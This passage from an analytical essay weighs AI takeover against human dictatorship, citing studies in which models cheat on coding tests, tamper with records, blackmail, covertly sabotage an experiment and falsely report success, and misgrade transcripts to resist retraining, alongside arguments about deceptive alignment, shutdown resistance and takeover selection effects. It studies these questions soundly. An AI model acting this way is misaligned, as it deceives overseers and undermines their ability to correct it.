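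In the earlier exchange, Greenblatt had denied favouring humans because of their species. In his ideal future, very little of the universe would go to literal humans, because reflection would reveal something better. He worried about how an AI that took over would have acquired its goals, perhaps through training that rewarded it for tricking its overseers and ruthlessly pursuing reward. That worry is a prediction about behaviour, which evidence could prove wrong.

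The charge of bias does apply to anyone who considers human takeover better simply because the ruler is human. Giving up that preference removes the human's automatic advantage, but it doesn't show that any particular AI would do better.

Some people would defend the preference openly. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must be recognisably human in its values, with the hope for a "worthy successor" quite unlike us. Someone who holds the first view has a reason to prefer human takeover, but not a strong one, because a dictator would preserve his own version of human values, which may leave out most of what other people love about being human.

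### Counting only people now alive

Under some standards, long-run value doesn't matter. Someone who cares only about people now alive would judge each takeover by who survives it and how they live afterwards, not by what happens to distant galaxies.

In another invented case, an AI takeover has even odds of killing everyone or leaving everyone in comfort, while a human dictator kills one person in ten and oppresses the rest. If a life under his rule is worth 60% of a comfortable one, the human takeover preserves 54% of the value (0.9 × 60%) and the AI takeover an expected 50%. If it is worth only 40%, the human takeover preserves 36%, and the AI takeover is better despite its far higher expected death toll. The answer depends mostly on how miserable the dictatorship would be and on the chance of extinction, which has to be estimated from separate evidence.

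Greenblatt's standard has almost the opposite emphasis. He wrote in 2023 that human extinction after an AI takeover was unlikely, and that it would not be much worse than a full takeover that spared everyone, because the AI would have the rest of the universe in either case. Someone who counts only people alive today would see the largest possible difference between those two outcomes.

### Putting suffering first

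In the table's invented example, human takeover is twice as likely as AI takeover to lead to a good future. That advantage doesn't matter to someone who gives preventing suffering absolute priority over creating happiness. They would compare only the chances of a hellish future, which human takeover is four times as likely to produce (2% against 0.5%). They wouldn't consider an empty universe a loss, so they would rank an AI that killed nobody but filled space with unfeeling machinery among the better possible rulers.

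A less absolute position can lead to a similar conclusion. Forethought's essay on compromise considers moral views that limit how good the world can be but not how bad. On these views, a large enough hell outweighs any amount of good elsewhere, so even a small difference between the two takeovers in the chance of such a hell could determine which is worse.

People who put suffering first need not prefer AI takeover. The 2% and 0.5% were invented, and an AI indifferent to pain might cause a great deal of it in the minds it built to work for it. Tomasik, who puts suffering first, ended up with a near tie. MacAskill expects missed chances for good to be more common than the creation of bad things, and suspects, without much confidence, that improving good futures is usually the better use of effort.

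### Rule without consent

MacAskill sets aside whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. Many people would consider this a large omission. They would object to a takeover because nobody agreed to it, even if the ruler governed superbly.

Neither takeover would have the consent of the people it ruled. If that is equally bad in both cases, it doesn't affect which takeover is worse. To change the ranking, one has to specify whose consent matters, or what exactly is wrong with ruling people without it.

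If only human consent matters, and the wrong is what Bales calls disenfranchisement, AI takeover looks worse because a dictatorship still leaves one human in charge. But that is little comfort to the other eight billion people, and anyone who thinks the wrong is each person's subjection to someone else's will has no reason to count it in the dictator's favour.

If AIs can have moral status too, human takeover may be the worse of the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that owning such a being is wrong even if it enjoys its work. A dictator with an army of obedient AIs might then be ruling both humans and AIs without their consent, and the AIs could far outnumber the humans. Bentham's Bulldog, who defends handing power to AIs, argues that keeping humans in charge could deny a voice to vast numbers of digital minds, and proposes giving AIs political rights, possibly while humans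 keep control of nearby resources. An AI that seized power would not have let humans choose such an arrangement.

One takeover could also be worse because whoever carries it out is more to blame. A dictator knows that other people have a claim to govern themselves, and overrides it. If an AI can't understand such a claim, the AI itself may do no wrong by taking over, even if the result is a catastrophe. On this view, human takeover can be the greater wrong even if AI takeover would probably leave the worse future.

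## Do AI systems behave better than people?

By most of these standards, a takeover goes better if the ruler has better values. In Forethought's note, Davidson starts by comparing the groups that rulers would come from. He predicts that future AI systems will, on average, live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. This comparison is only a starting point, because whoever seizes power may be far from average.

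Davidson's explanation is that people and AIs learn from different rewards. Selfishness benefited our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, so people have a strong instinct for it. Parents, teachers and courts punish the selfishness they notice, but they can't read thoughts or watch anyone all day, so subtler kinds are still rewarded. A language model also begins by learning from text that includes plenty of selfishness and malice. Developers then train it further by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. The developers choose what to reward, can monitor the model constantly, and can reward kindness far more often than anyone rewards a child for it. Davidson thinks this should outweigh an occasional reward for something bad.

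But raters can only reward what looks good to them. Davidson concedes that as AIs become superhuman, developers may increasingly reward them for making their work look better than it is. He hopes developers can "bootstrap" by using AIs they already trust to check slightly stronger ones. A commenter on Forethought's note thought it quite unlikely that anyone could detect superhuman selfishness.

The same commenter found the story about people too simple, since people often offer strangers an even split in experiments. Incentives might explain more. A restaurant chain may give better service than a single owner because it has more reputation to lose, and a company whose model talks to millions of people has a similar reason to make the model behave well. The commenter expected AI agents to act much like people with the same opportunities and incentives.

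### Games with strangers

Economists have long used simple games to measure generosity and cooperation, and researchers now give the same games to language models. In the *dictator game*, one player receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that participants rated the same split as most appropriate whether a person or a model was dividing the money.

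The *prisoner's dilemma* tests cooperation. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, though both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperated about 37% of the time in separate experiments, but this is a rough benchmark because they played only once, while the models could build up trust over several rounds.

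Some models cooperated much more than people and others much less. Cooperation was more closely tied to a model's developer than to its size or generation. Anthropic's four largest models scored between 69% and 71.5%. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These results support Davidson's view that developers shape how their models behave. They give less support to his expectation that the behaviour will stay good, because cooperation can change so much from one release to the next.

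The last round is especially informative because the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with a typical 10–20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, then defected every time in the tenth. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may have cooperated because they were disinclined to reason backwards from the end of the game, not because they valued cooperation for its own sake.

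Some models' cooperation is also fragile. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. People give away an average of 28% in the dictator game, and none of the models matched that. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where human averages range from 20% to 50%, ten of the models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two hardly ever did. Listing the same two options in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and telling another to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. Cooperation that changes so easily is poor evidence that a model cares about the other player.

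Giving people and models the same task avoids the problem of borrowed benchmarks. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people, Claude and GPT-4o each decided how much of 30 cents to give someone, after learning whether that person had used statistical odds to make a judgement or had treated everyone alike. The models kept to a familiar idea of fairness, always giving either nothing or exactly half. People used the full range, and some gave away everything, which no model did.

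People in such experiments usually keep what they don't give away. A model has no use for money, so it gives up nothing by being generous. A commenter on Forethought's note guessed that Claude is probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Westerner, and that most other models are about the same or a bit worse. The commenter also thought models might look less generous if they had something to lose. But the lack of stakes also makes the bad results harder to interpret. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing by defecting, and it may have treated the game as a puzzle with a correct answer.

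Models' statements about their own conduct are even weaker evidence. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that several openly available models gave more honest answers to moral dilemmas when they reasoned first. But *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked five models whether they would take shortcuts, then gave them programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. Their answers correlated only weakly with what they did (0.30, which could easily be chance with so few models). People also often behave worse than they say they will.

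### Cheating and sabotage at work

Models increasingly work with tools and little supervision, and researchers have tested how they behave when honest work would fail. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) gave 44 model versions small programming tasks with written instructions and five automatic tests. The fifth test contradicted the instructions. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes, but it could pass the fifth test only by denying that "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" is one. An honest agent could write a correct program, let the last test fail and tell the user why.

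The agents cheated in 64% of 2,640 attempts, nearly always by adding code that gave the wrong answer the test required. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, since almost all of the cheating programs passed the four sound tests. Threats made little difference. Agents cheated in 61% of attempts when told that failure would get them shut down and replaced, and in 65% without that threat. The researchers estimate that about half of the cheating agents' final reports mentioned the conflict, so some of the cheating was fairly open.

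The newest models cheated at very different rates. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 never cheated, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon cheated in 13% of attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 90%. The low rates for Claude and GPT models are recent. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated once in 60 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, cheated 97% of the time, only two months before GPT-6.1 Sol came out. Someone judging AI character by this test would have reached a much gloomier conclusion in June than they would now from the latest Claude and GPT models.

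*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put AI agents in teams with a silent, an honest or a cheating colleague. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, even when their colleague did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest colleague and 98% of the time with a cheating one.

Neither experiment included people, so neither shows whether a random programmer would have been more honest. The simulated workplaces that have produced the most alarming results didn't include people either. In a study by Anthropic in 2025, models from every developer tested sometimes turned to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic called a still more extreme experiment, in which a model could let an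 executive die, "extremely contrived". An office worker who blackmailed his boss in 79% of such situations would be an unusually bad person, but he would know from long experience that the office was real, and a model might not.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI working in a laboratory had objected to an experiment that would remove an AI's ability to report on itself, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and then reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did. Several of those ten blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

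In another scenario, a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave and tuned them against particular models, so the rates don't rank the models fairly or show how often they would misbehave in ordinary work.

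Claude did worst in a test that involved its own moral concerns. It had to grade transcripts in which another AI had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The correct grade was "non-compliant". When Claude Mythos Preview was told that this grade would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong grade 86% of the time. When it was told that a "compliant" grade would be used to discourage compliance, the error rate fell to 17%. When explicitly allowed to decline, it usually did, but it still gave the wrong grade in 4% of cases.

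The model deceived the people relying on it in order to protect its values, a motive many people would sympathise with. An AI could score well on kindness and still do this, so how kindly an AI usually behaves is a poor guide to whether it will defer to people who disagree with it.

### What training on tasks might do

Davidson's own biggest doubt is about how developers will train future models. Because they are running out of internet text, they may rely heavily on automated environments, where a model writes software, plays games or does research and a program scores the result. This training rewards whatever makes a model productive, such as having a clear plan, making progress every minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require, but it doesn't reward kindness. Training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness could become a small part of a model's overall training.

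Davidson doesn't expect this to make AIs selfish or cruel unless the scoring accidentally rewards it. He worries that they would care about too little, and that an AI in charge might waste large parts of the future on things with no value to people, though he still expects it to create a lot of value. The danger would vary by occupation. An AI counsellor would get plenty of training in how to treat people, while an AI that manages warehouses might get hardly any. He suggests training software agents inside virtual companies, with colleagues and customers, and occasionally rating how the agents treat them.

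For the same reason, evhub doubted on LessWrong that alignment would be easy. evhub thought it might be easy for models trained mostly on text with a little RLHF, but expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results. Another commenter replied that training data would still matter most, so developers could control a model's values by controlling its data.

Automated scoring can also teach a model to cheat, if cheating gets a higher score, and the model might then misbehave in other situations. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that openly available models became more broadly dishonest after training on examples of bad behaviour. This is some evidence that misconduct can spread, although learning from bad examples differs from discovering that cheating raises the score.

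Eight models took both the coding test by Ozer and colleagues and the fraud test by Lynch and colleagues, which gives a rough idea of whether cheats at one are villains at the other:

| Model | Cheated on coding tasks | Tampered with company records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 65% |
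| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 85% |

The four models that tampered most were all frequent cheats, but Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated on every coding task and never touched the records. A habit of gaming tests evidently doesn't have to come with a willingness to hide fraud. (The comparison can't show what would have happened if the same model had received different training.)

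Anthropic has investigated why its own models resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether rewards for completing tasks had encouraged it, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools that an agent uses. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from stories about AI, many of which show AI behaving badly.

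Training on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In related experiments, gains from training on Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging for Davidson because they suggest that a modest amount of moral instruction can affect behaviour in quite different work, but they come from a developer studying its own, now older, models.

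Events outside the laboratory are less reassuring. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in trying to complete their assignments, but it found no sign that they were pursuing any other goal. This behaviour is close to the narrow drive to finish a job that Davidson feared, and it was harmful even without a wider goal. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

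Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but it found that the tendency to explain away evidence had not increased during training on tasks, and that more alignment exercises reduced it. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of simulated repeats, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, the highest rate. But Anthropic also warned that cheating in training gets harder to prevent as models become more capable.

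### Is acting good the same as being good?

Several readers of Forethought's note objected that today's models only act nice. One described Claude as a fictional character that the underlying AI plays because its training and instructions call for it. The same AI can play villains, and users can often talk it out of the nice role. Kutasov and colleagues have since found some support for this in an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

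A more serious version of the objection, which doesn't depend on role-play, concerns an AI that wants something its developers would hate and is clever enough to understand its situation. If it shows what it wants during training, the developers will change it, so its best plan is to behave perfectly until they can no longer stop it. An AI with good goals would also behave perfectly. Training adjusts a model according to its behavior, so it provides no way to distinguish the two.

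If good and bad AIs are equally likely to behave well in training, good behaviour isn't evidence of good goals. Someone who initially gave an AI a one-in-ten chance of having good goals should still do so after a million polite conversations. This argument applies only to an AI that is capable and far-sighted enough to hide bad goals by behaving well in training. Some models cheat on simple programming tests and admit it half the time, so they don't hide their faults well.

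One commenter doubted that developers could give a model good goals before it becomes clever enough to fake them, because early in training a model has only vague tendencies, which are weak evidence of the goals a more coherent successor will have.

Others asked what it would mean for Claude to differ from the role it plays. One commenter argued that if someone plays a part in every relevant situation, that part is who they are. Another reader compared Claude to an alien that is nice only because people would otherwise kill it. The first commenter asked for evidence that Claude would turn nasty if someone fooled it into thinking it ruled the world. The other reader conceded that the current Claude would probably stay nice, but worried about its far more capable successors.

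The argument about masks seems right about what a character is, but it depends on the role holding in *every* relevant situation, and developers can't test a situation that has never arisen. Gemini 3 Pro was a fairly good partner for nine rounds and defected in the one round where nobody could punish it. In its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide before acting whether it was in a test, and Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. Good behaviour is better evidence when the AI could have gained from behaving badly and had no reason to think anyone was watching. Researchers have very little evidence of that kind for any AI with a realistic chance of taking power.

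### Would mistaken goals be alien?

If training does go wrong, much depends on which goals the AI ends up with. Davidson expects them to be goals that people recognise rather than something bizarre, because he argues that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that people and AIs both pick up. He also expects developers largely to succeed in instilling good goals, since they will be trying hard to do so.

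The critic on LessWrong who had stressed how often AI systems learn unintended goals saw no reason to expect those goals to be recognisable, and cited a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. Someone replied that the example showed a system learning the wrong goal, but not an unrecognisable one, since rulers are familiar objects. The critic accepted this, and said that the goals of more complex systems would probably be harder to put into human terms, but admitted to having no strong evidence for it.

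Research on how models work internally gives the critic some support. Researchers sometimes describe in plain words what part of a model seems to do, then replace that part with something that does what the description says. According to one commenter, the replacement often fails, which suggests that the model's concepts don't match the human descriptions very well.

Even familiar concepts might not last, because a superintelligent AI might outgrow its original values. Davidson compares this to people a thousand years ago, who might have said that only God was good (though they also loved their friends, food and games). People gave up that view as they learned more. Davidson thinks critics make too much of the risk that an AI's values will change, because human values would probably also change as people learned more.

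The misconduct seen so far has had recognisable motives, such as finishing a task or protecting another AI. This is weak evidence for Davidson's view, partly because researchers look for kinds of misconduct they can already imagine. Recognisable goals can also be worthless. For example, Davidson's own list of drives that task training might produce includes a liking for well-organised code. An AI that filled the galaxies with well-organised code that benefited no one would be no better than one whose goals we couldn't describe.

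## What does a takeover reveal about the values of whoever carried it out?

Most AIs and most people will never try to take over the world, so the average conduct of either group is a poor guide to the few that would. Because of this *selection effect*, the fact that someone seized power is itself evidence about their values. A city whose people are kinder on average can still have crueller burglars than the city next door if its people vary more in kindness.

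### If bad values cause takeovers

In Forethought's note, Davidson sketches two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values, on a scale from evil to saintly. The AI curve sits closer to the saintly end but is much wider, because we know roughly how human values vary and very little about what future AIs will care about. A line marks how bad a human's or AI's values must be before they would seize power.

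The graph has no numbers, so the ones below are invented. The average person scores 0 for values and the average AI scores 1. The spread (standard deviation) is 1 point for people and 3 for AIs, which means about two-thirds of each group score within that distance of their group's average. Anyone who scores below −1 seizes power.

| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 3 |
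| Share who would seize power | 16% | 25% |
| Average values of those who would | −1.5 | −2.8 |

For humans, the line is one standard deviation below average, and the people below it average 1.53 standard deviations below, a score of −1.5. For AIs, the line is only two-thirds of a standard deviation below average, and those below it average 1.27 standard deviations below. But a standard deviation is 3 points for AIs, so their average score is 1 − (1.27 × 3), or −2.8. The AIs that become rulers are therefore worse on average than the humans who do, even though AIs as a whole have the better average.

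This happens only because the AI curve is so wide. If its spread were about 1.2 instead of 3, AIs and humans that seized power would have almost equally bad values.

The human curve shows how real people differ, whereas the AI curve mostly shows our ignorance about a system nobody has built yet and could be narrowed by research. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to expect a narrower AI curve. AIs learn from human writing first, so they understand early on what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. The essay concedes that an AI could understand the concepts without caring about them.

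### If disobedience causes takeovers

Davidson says the line he draws isn't quite the right way to think about the problem. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their drive to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term goals. "All consequentialists want to take over!" he writes. A consequentialist judges actions only by their results, and more power makes almost any result easier to achieve. A saintly consequentialist might want to rule the world to end poverty, while a callous AI with a strong respect for rules would not try to take over.

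To put this into the model, give everyone a second score, for restraint, meaning how far they respect rules and accept correction. For an AI, this is roughly corrigibility. Anyone at least one standard deviation below their group's average for restraint now seizes power, whatever their values. How bad those values are likely to be depends on the correlation between the two scores. At 0, a lack of restraint reveals nothing about values, and at 1, it reveals everything. The formula is:

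expected values = average − (1.53 × correlation × spread)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 for humans and 0.2 for AIs:

- humans: 0 − (1.53 × 0.6 × 1) = −0.9
- AIs: 1 − (1.53 × 0.2 × 3) = +0.1

The order has reversed, and an AI that seizes power now has slightly better values than the average person. The original order returns once the AI correlation exceeds about 0.42.

All these inputs are illustrative, but the result depends most on the AI correlation. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 would lower the AI's expected score by 1.8 points, because the wide spread multiplies its effect. The same change in the human correlation would lower a human ruler's expected score by only 0.6 points.

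Even where AIs and humans who seize power have the same average score, the AIs' scores vary more. At an AI correlation of 0.42, about 15% of the AIs that seized power would score above +2, which is better than about 98% of people. About 13% would score below −4, worse than all but a few people in 100,000. Almost no human ruler would score in either range. Someone who thinks that only a few possible futures are mostly great might prefer the AI because it has a better chance of excellent values. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might prefer the human, if very low scores mean cruelty and not just indifference.

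### How strict is the selection?

The model assumes that 16% of each group would seize power, but there is no particular reason for the shares to be equal. Davidson suspects that the selection effect among humans could be very strong. If only one person in a thousand had little enough restraint to seize power, those people would average 3.4 standard deviations below normal for restraint, and the expected score for their values would be −2.0. The AI would then be the worse ruler only if the AI correlation exceeded 0.66.

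Selection among AIs may be much weaker. Davidson points out that a superhuman AI might be able to gain power very easily, so even one with fairly ordinary restraint might take it. If half of all AIs would do so, those that did would have expected values of +0.5, given a correlation of 0.2. If every AI would, we would learn nothing new about an AI's values from its takeover.

The route to power also affects which people end up in control. One commenter on Forethought's note imagined AI companies that were too cautious to use their models for research but didn't protect them from theft. Control would then go to people able and willing to break into a large company or the US government, and the commenter expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people in control would be better on average. Whether or not security was good, an AI that took over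 would be one willing to scheme against humans. The commenter's argument therefore counts against human takeover mainly where security is poor.

### Could good values survive when corrigibility fails?

Davidson treats an AI takeover as only a "moderate update" towards thinking the AI has bad values, because making an AI corrigible may face obstacles that giving it good values doesn't. He cites work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence.

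*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces some of MIRI's arguments, explains the main obstacle. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people changing that goal, because the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Even an AI devoted to human welfare has this reason, since it would expect people to be worse off if its developers made it care about something else.

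MIRI studied a simple version of the problem, in which an AI follows instructions until someone presses a button and then shuts down. Suppose the AI expects 10 points for carrying on. If it would get fewer than 10 for shutting down after the button is pressed, it will try to keep people away from the button. An award of 10 would make the AI indifferent, but if something went wrong with its work and it then expected only 6 points for carrying on, it would gain by frightening someone into pressing the button. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, but nobody found a good solution.

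The post calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. If that is right, making an AI more capable could reduce its corrigibility without making its values worse, which would keep the correlation low.

Current models provide some support. When a Claude model gave false grades to protect other AIs' refusals to help with surveillance, its deference failed because of its moral concerns. OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested a model trained in the usual way on seven desirable traits. It scored 0.26 for corrigibility, its lowest result, and 0.53 for fairness, its highest. They list corrigibility among the relative weaknesses of recent models, even though overall scores have improved from one generation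 to the next. (The test for one trait may simply be harder than the test for another.)

### Why both might fail together

Anthropic trains Claude to have good values and, as a separate aim, to accept human oversight. Its constitution for Claude gives oversight priority for now, because training may leave a model with flawed values it doesn't know about. But oversight is a useful backup only if it tends to hold when values fail, so it gives less protection the more often the two fail together.

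Careless or rushed training could damage both an AI's corrigibility and its values. Davidson accepts that if efforts to make an AI corrigible failed, efforts to give it good values probably went less well too. He goes further in his summary than in his detailed argument, writing that a takeover suggests alignment techniques "completely failed". The January version of Forethought's note made the same suggestion, but added that a takeover mostly shows a failure to instil norms such as corrigibility and not lying. In both versions he thinks the selection effect makes AI takeover look worse than it otherwise would, but not by enough to change his overall leaning.

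MIRI's arguments also support a high correlation between corrigibility failure and bad values, because developers need corrigibility to repair them. Even optimists expect to find and correct mistakes in an AI's goals over many rounds. An AI that learned to resist correction after the second round would keep whatever mistakes remained, so the earlier corrigibility fails, the worse the AI's values will be. Davidson therefore can't rely on MIRI's pessimism about corrigibility without also answering its pessimism about values.

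An AI that starts out with good values might also lose them before it takes over. In an interview written up by Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms argues that any ambitious preference about the world, even one we share, will become distorted as an AI repeatedly improves itself. He expects this to end in a violent takeover attempt once the AI is strong enough. Harms would rather build an AI that has no views about how the world should be, defers entirely to its operators, and doesn't mind being shut down.

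That design would also make misbehaviour easier to interpret. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* objected that if developers give an AI complicated goals, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning sign, because it might be malfunctioning or it might be acting on the values they gave it. If an AI built only to obey took over, nobody could explain the takeover as the result of good values it had been given.

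Jagadeesh and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code also began to deceive people, give harmful advice and sabotage safety research. One explanation is that the training brings out a harmful persona, which affects everything the model does. An AI that lost its corrigibility in this way might also lose its kindness.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts on LessWrong as evhub, agreed with Davidson about worlds where alignment is easy but not about worlds where it is hard. He added that reasoning like Davidson's is a large part of why easy worlds still carry substantial existential risk, especially if people don't realise they are in one.

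Another commenter argued that in a hard world, we would learn nothing about an AI's goals from its takeover. They already expected any AI capable of taking over to have bad goals, and didn't expect one with good goals to be much less likely to take over. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an AI has bad goals, and that it has a 90% chance of taking over if its goals are bad and an 80% chance if they are good. A takeover would then raise the chance that its goals are bad from 95% to only about 95.5%.

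Someone who doesn't know which kind of world they live in can learn more from a takeover. In another invented example, 80 out of 100 worlds are easy and 20 are hard. An AI takes over in 10% of the easy worlds and 60% of the hard ones. Its values score +1 in an easy world and −3 in a hard one, whether or not it takes over.

| | Easy worlds | Hard worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 80 | 20 |
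| AI takeovers | 8 | 12 |
| AI's values | +1 | −3 |

Before any takeover, the AI's values have an expected score of +0.2. But 12 of the 20 takeovers happen in hard worlds, so after a takeover the expected score is −1.4, which is worse than the −0.9 for a human ruler. The score falls only because a takeover is evidence that the world is hard, since within each kind of world a takeover reveals nothing about the AI's values.

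The difficulty of alignment is therefore one possible cause of the correlation in the earlier model. This supports Hubinger's reply to Davidson that difficulty affects how bad an AI takeover would be, as well as how likely it is. It also means someone can be optimistic about alignment and still expect an AI that takes over to be worse than a human who does. To agree with Davidson, they have to think that takeovers would be fairly common even in easy worlds, or that hard worlds are very rare. If only 5 of the 100 worlds were hard, and the other figures stayed the same, the expected score after an AI takeover would be about 0, well above the score after a human takeover.

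### What could measure the correlation?

Researchers can test many models and see whether those that behave well in one respect also behave well in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. A single factor explained 60% of the variation, much like the general factor in human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

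Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests, and found an average correlation of only 0.11. Putting figures from both studies into the formula, with the same average and spread as before, gives very different rulers:

| Measure | Correlation | Expected values of an AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and the general factor, 24 models | −0.11 | +1.5 |
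| Average pair of tests, 13 OpenAI models | 0.11 | +0.5 |
| Corrigibility and the general factor, 24 models | 0.47 | −1.1 |
| Average pair of behaviours, 24 models | 0.54 | −1.5 |
| Power-seeking and the general factor, 24 models | 0.74 | −2.4 |

The human ruler's −0.9 falls in the middle, so the choice of measure decides which takeover looks worse. Power-seeking seems the most relevant behaviour, and it gives the bleakest result for AI. But self-preservation, which covers how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown or modification, seems almost as relevant and gives the best result. (With only 24 models, −0.11 is hard to tell from zero, which would give +1.0.)

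The studies' results may differ partly because they covered different developers. Some companies invest more than others in every kind of good behaviour, which would produce a high correlation across nine developers and a lower one within OpenAI. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their result could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once. More capable models also did better overall, and capability accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. We can't tell from either explanation whether a particular AI that lost its corrigibility would lose its other good qualities.

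The tests may be too easy to settle the matter. Nearly all the models did well on the corrigibility scenarios, with an average of 4.6 out of 5, and a correlation is hard to detect when the scores barely differ. One self-preservation scenario consists only of asking a model whether it would want people to remove its kill switch, and a model could give the right answer without meaning it.

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports that most pairs of values overlap only weakly inside models, though honesty and harmlessness overlap more in one small model. Weak overlap would fit Davidson's view that one value can fail without the others. But the models studied are nowhere near able to take over, and an average across ordinary models may miss an extreme failure, in which a harmful persona could change all of a model's values at once.

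Deliberately damaging one trait and watching the others is more informative. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. The first had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, and its scores on three tests unrelated to health fell by 0.27 to 0.46. The second had gone through reinforcement learning, and a small share of that training rewarded good traits. Its health scores still fell by 0.31 and 0.21, but its other three scores fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. Because the first model had no reinforcement learning at all, the experiment can't show whether the second model's smaller drop on the unrelated tests came from the rewards for good traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

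That experiment did not directly train models to resist correction. A closer test would do so, without rewarding cruelty or dishonesty, and then check how the models treat people when the models believe nobody is watching. Researchers could repeat it with more capable models to see whether the link strengthens. If the link varied as much between training methods as the medical experiment suggests, no single correlation would hold for all AI, and the values of an AI that took over would depend heavily on who had trained it and how.

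## What would a person with secure, absolute power do?

A person who took over the world with an obedient superintelligence would have nothing to fear from anyone else. His behavior would depend on his character when he took power and on how power changed him. Psychologists have some evidence on both, but nobody they have studied has held power that was both absolute and secure.

### Who gets there

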